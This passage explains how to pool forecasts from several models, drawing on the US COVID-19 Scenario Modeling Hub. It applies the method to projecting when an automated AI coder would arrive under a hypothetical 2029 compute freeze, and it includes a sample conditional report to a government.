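Epidemiologists had to report conditional forecasts from several models during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* examines nearly 1.8 million projections from many teams, each made under stated scenarios. When the scenarios' assumptions held, a combination of the models was consistently more reliable than any single model. The organisers used a linear opinion pool, which averages the models' probabilities for each outcome and so preserves the differences between their forecasts.

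Pooling the models' forecasts is different from averaging their central estimates. For the 2029 freeze, the average of 1 year and 17 years is 9 years, which comfortably passes the three-year test but matches neither model. An opinion pool with equal weights would give about a 50% chance of passing. If the government gave Whitfill's basic model a weight of one in five, the chance would be about 20%. The pandemic teams got new data every week, so they could learn which models did well, whereas the weights for compute models come mostly from judgment. Some compute models also extrapolate the same METR data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

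The scenarios in the COVID-19 study stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before a new variant made their assumptions wrong. Compute forecasts also go out of date quickly, as the scenario based on OpenAI's 2025 spending plans did. A forecaster should therefore publish the conditions that would make her forecast obsolete.

For the 2029 freeze, a report to the government could read:

> Without a freeze, we expect the Automated Coder between 2029 and 2034, depending on how the time horizon grows. A freeze from January 2029 would delay an early-2030 arrival by about a year if AI coders can keep improving methods on existing chips, and by more than ten years if better methods need ever more experiments. We put the chance of a three-year delay at about 20%, based on our judgment of the two models. The delay would be longer if the milestone would otherwise come after 2030. We will withdraw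 this forecast if developers' compute departs from its expected path before the freeze, or if new measurements change the doubling time by more than a month.
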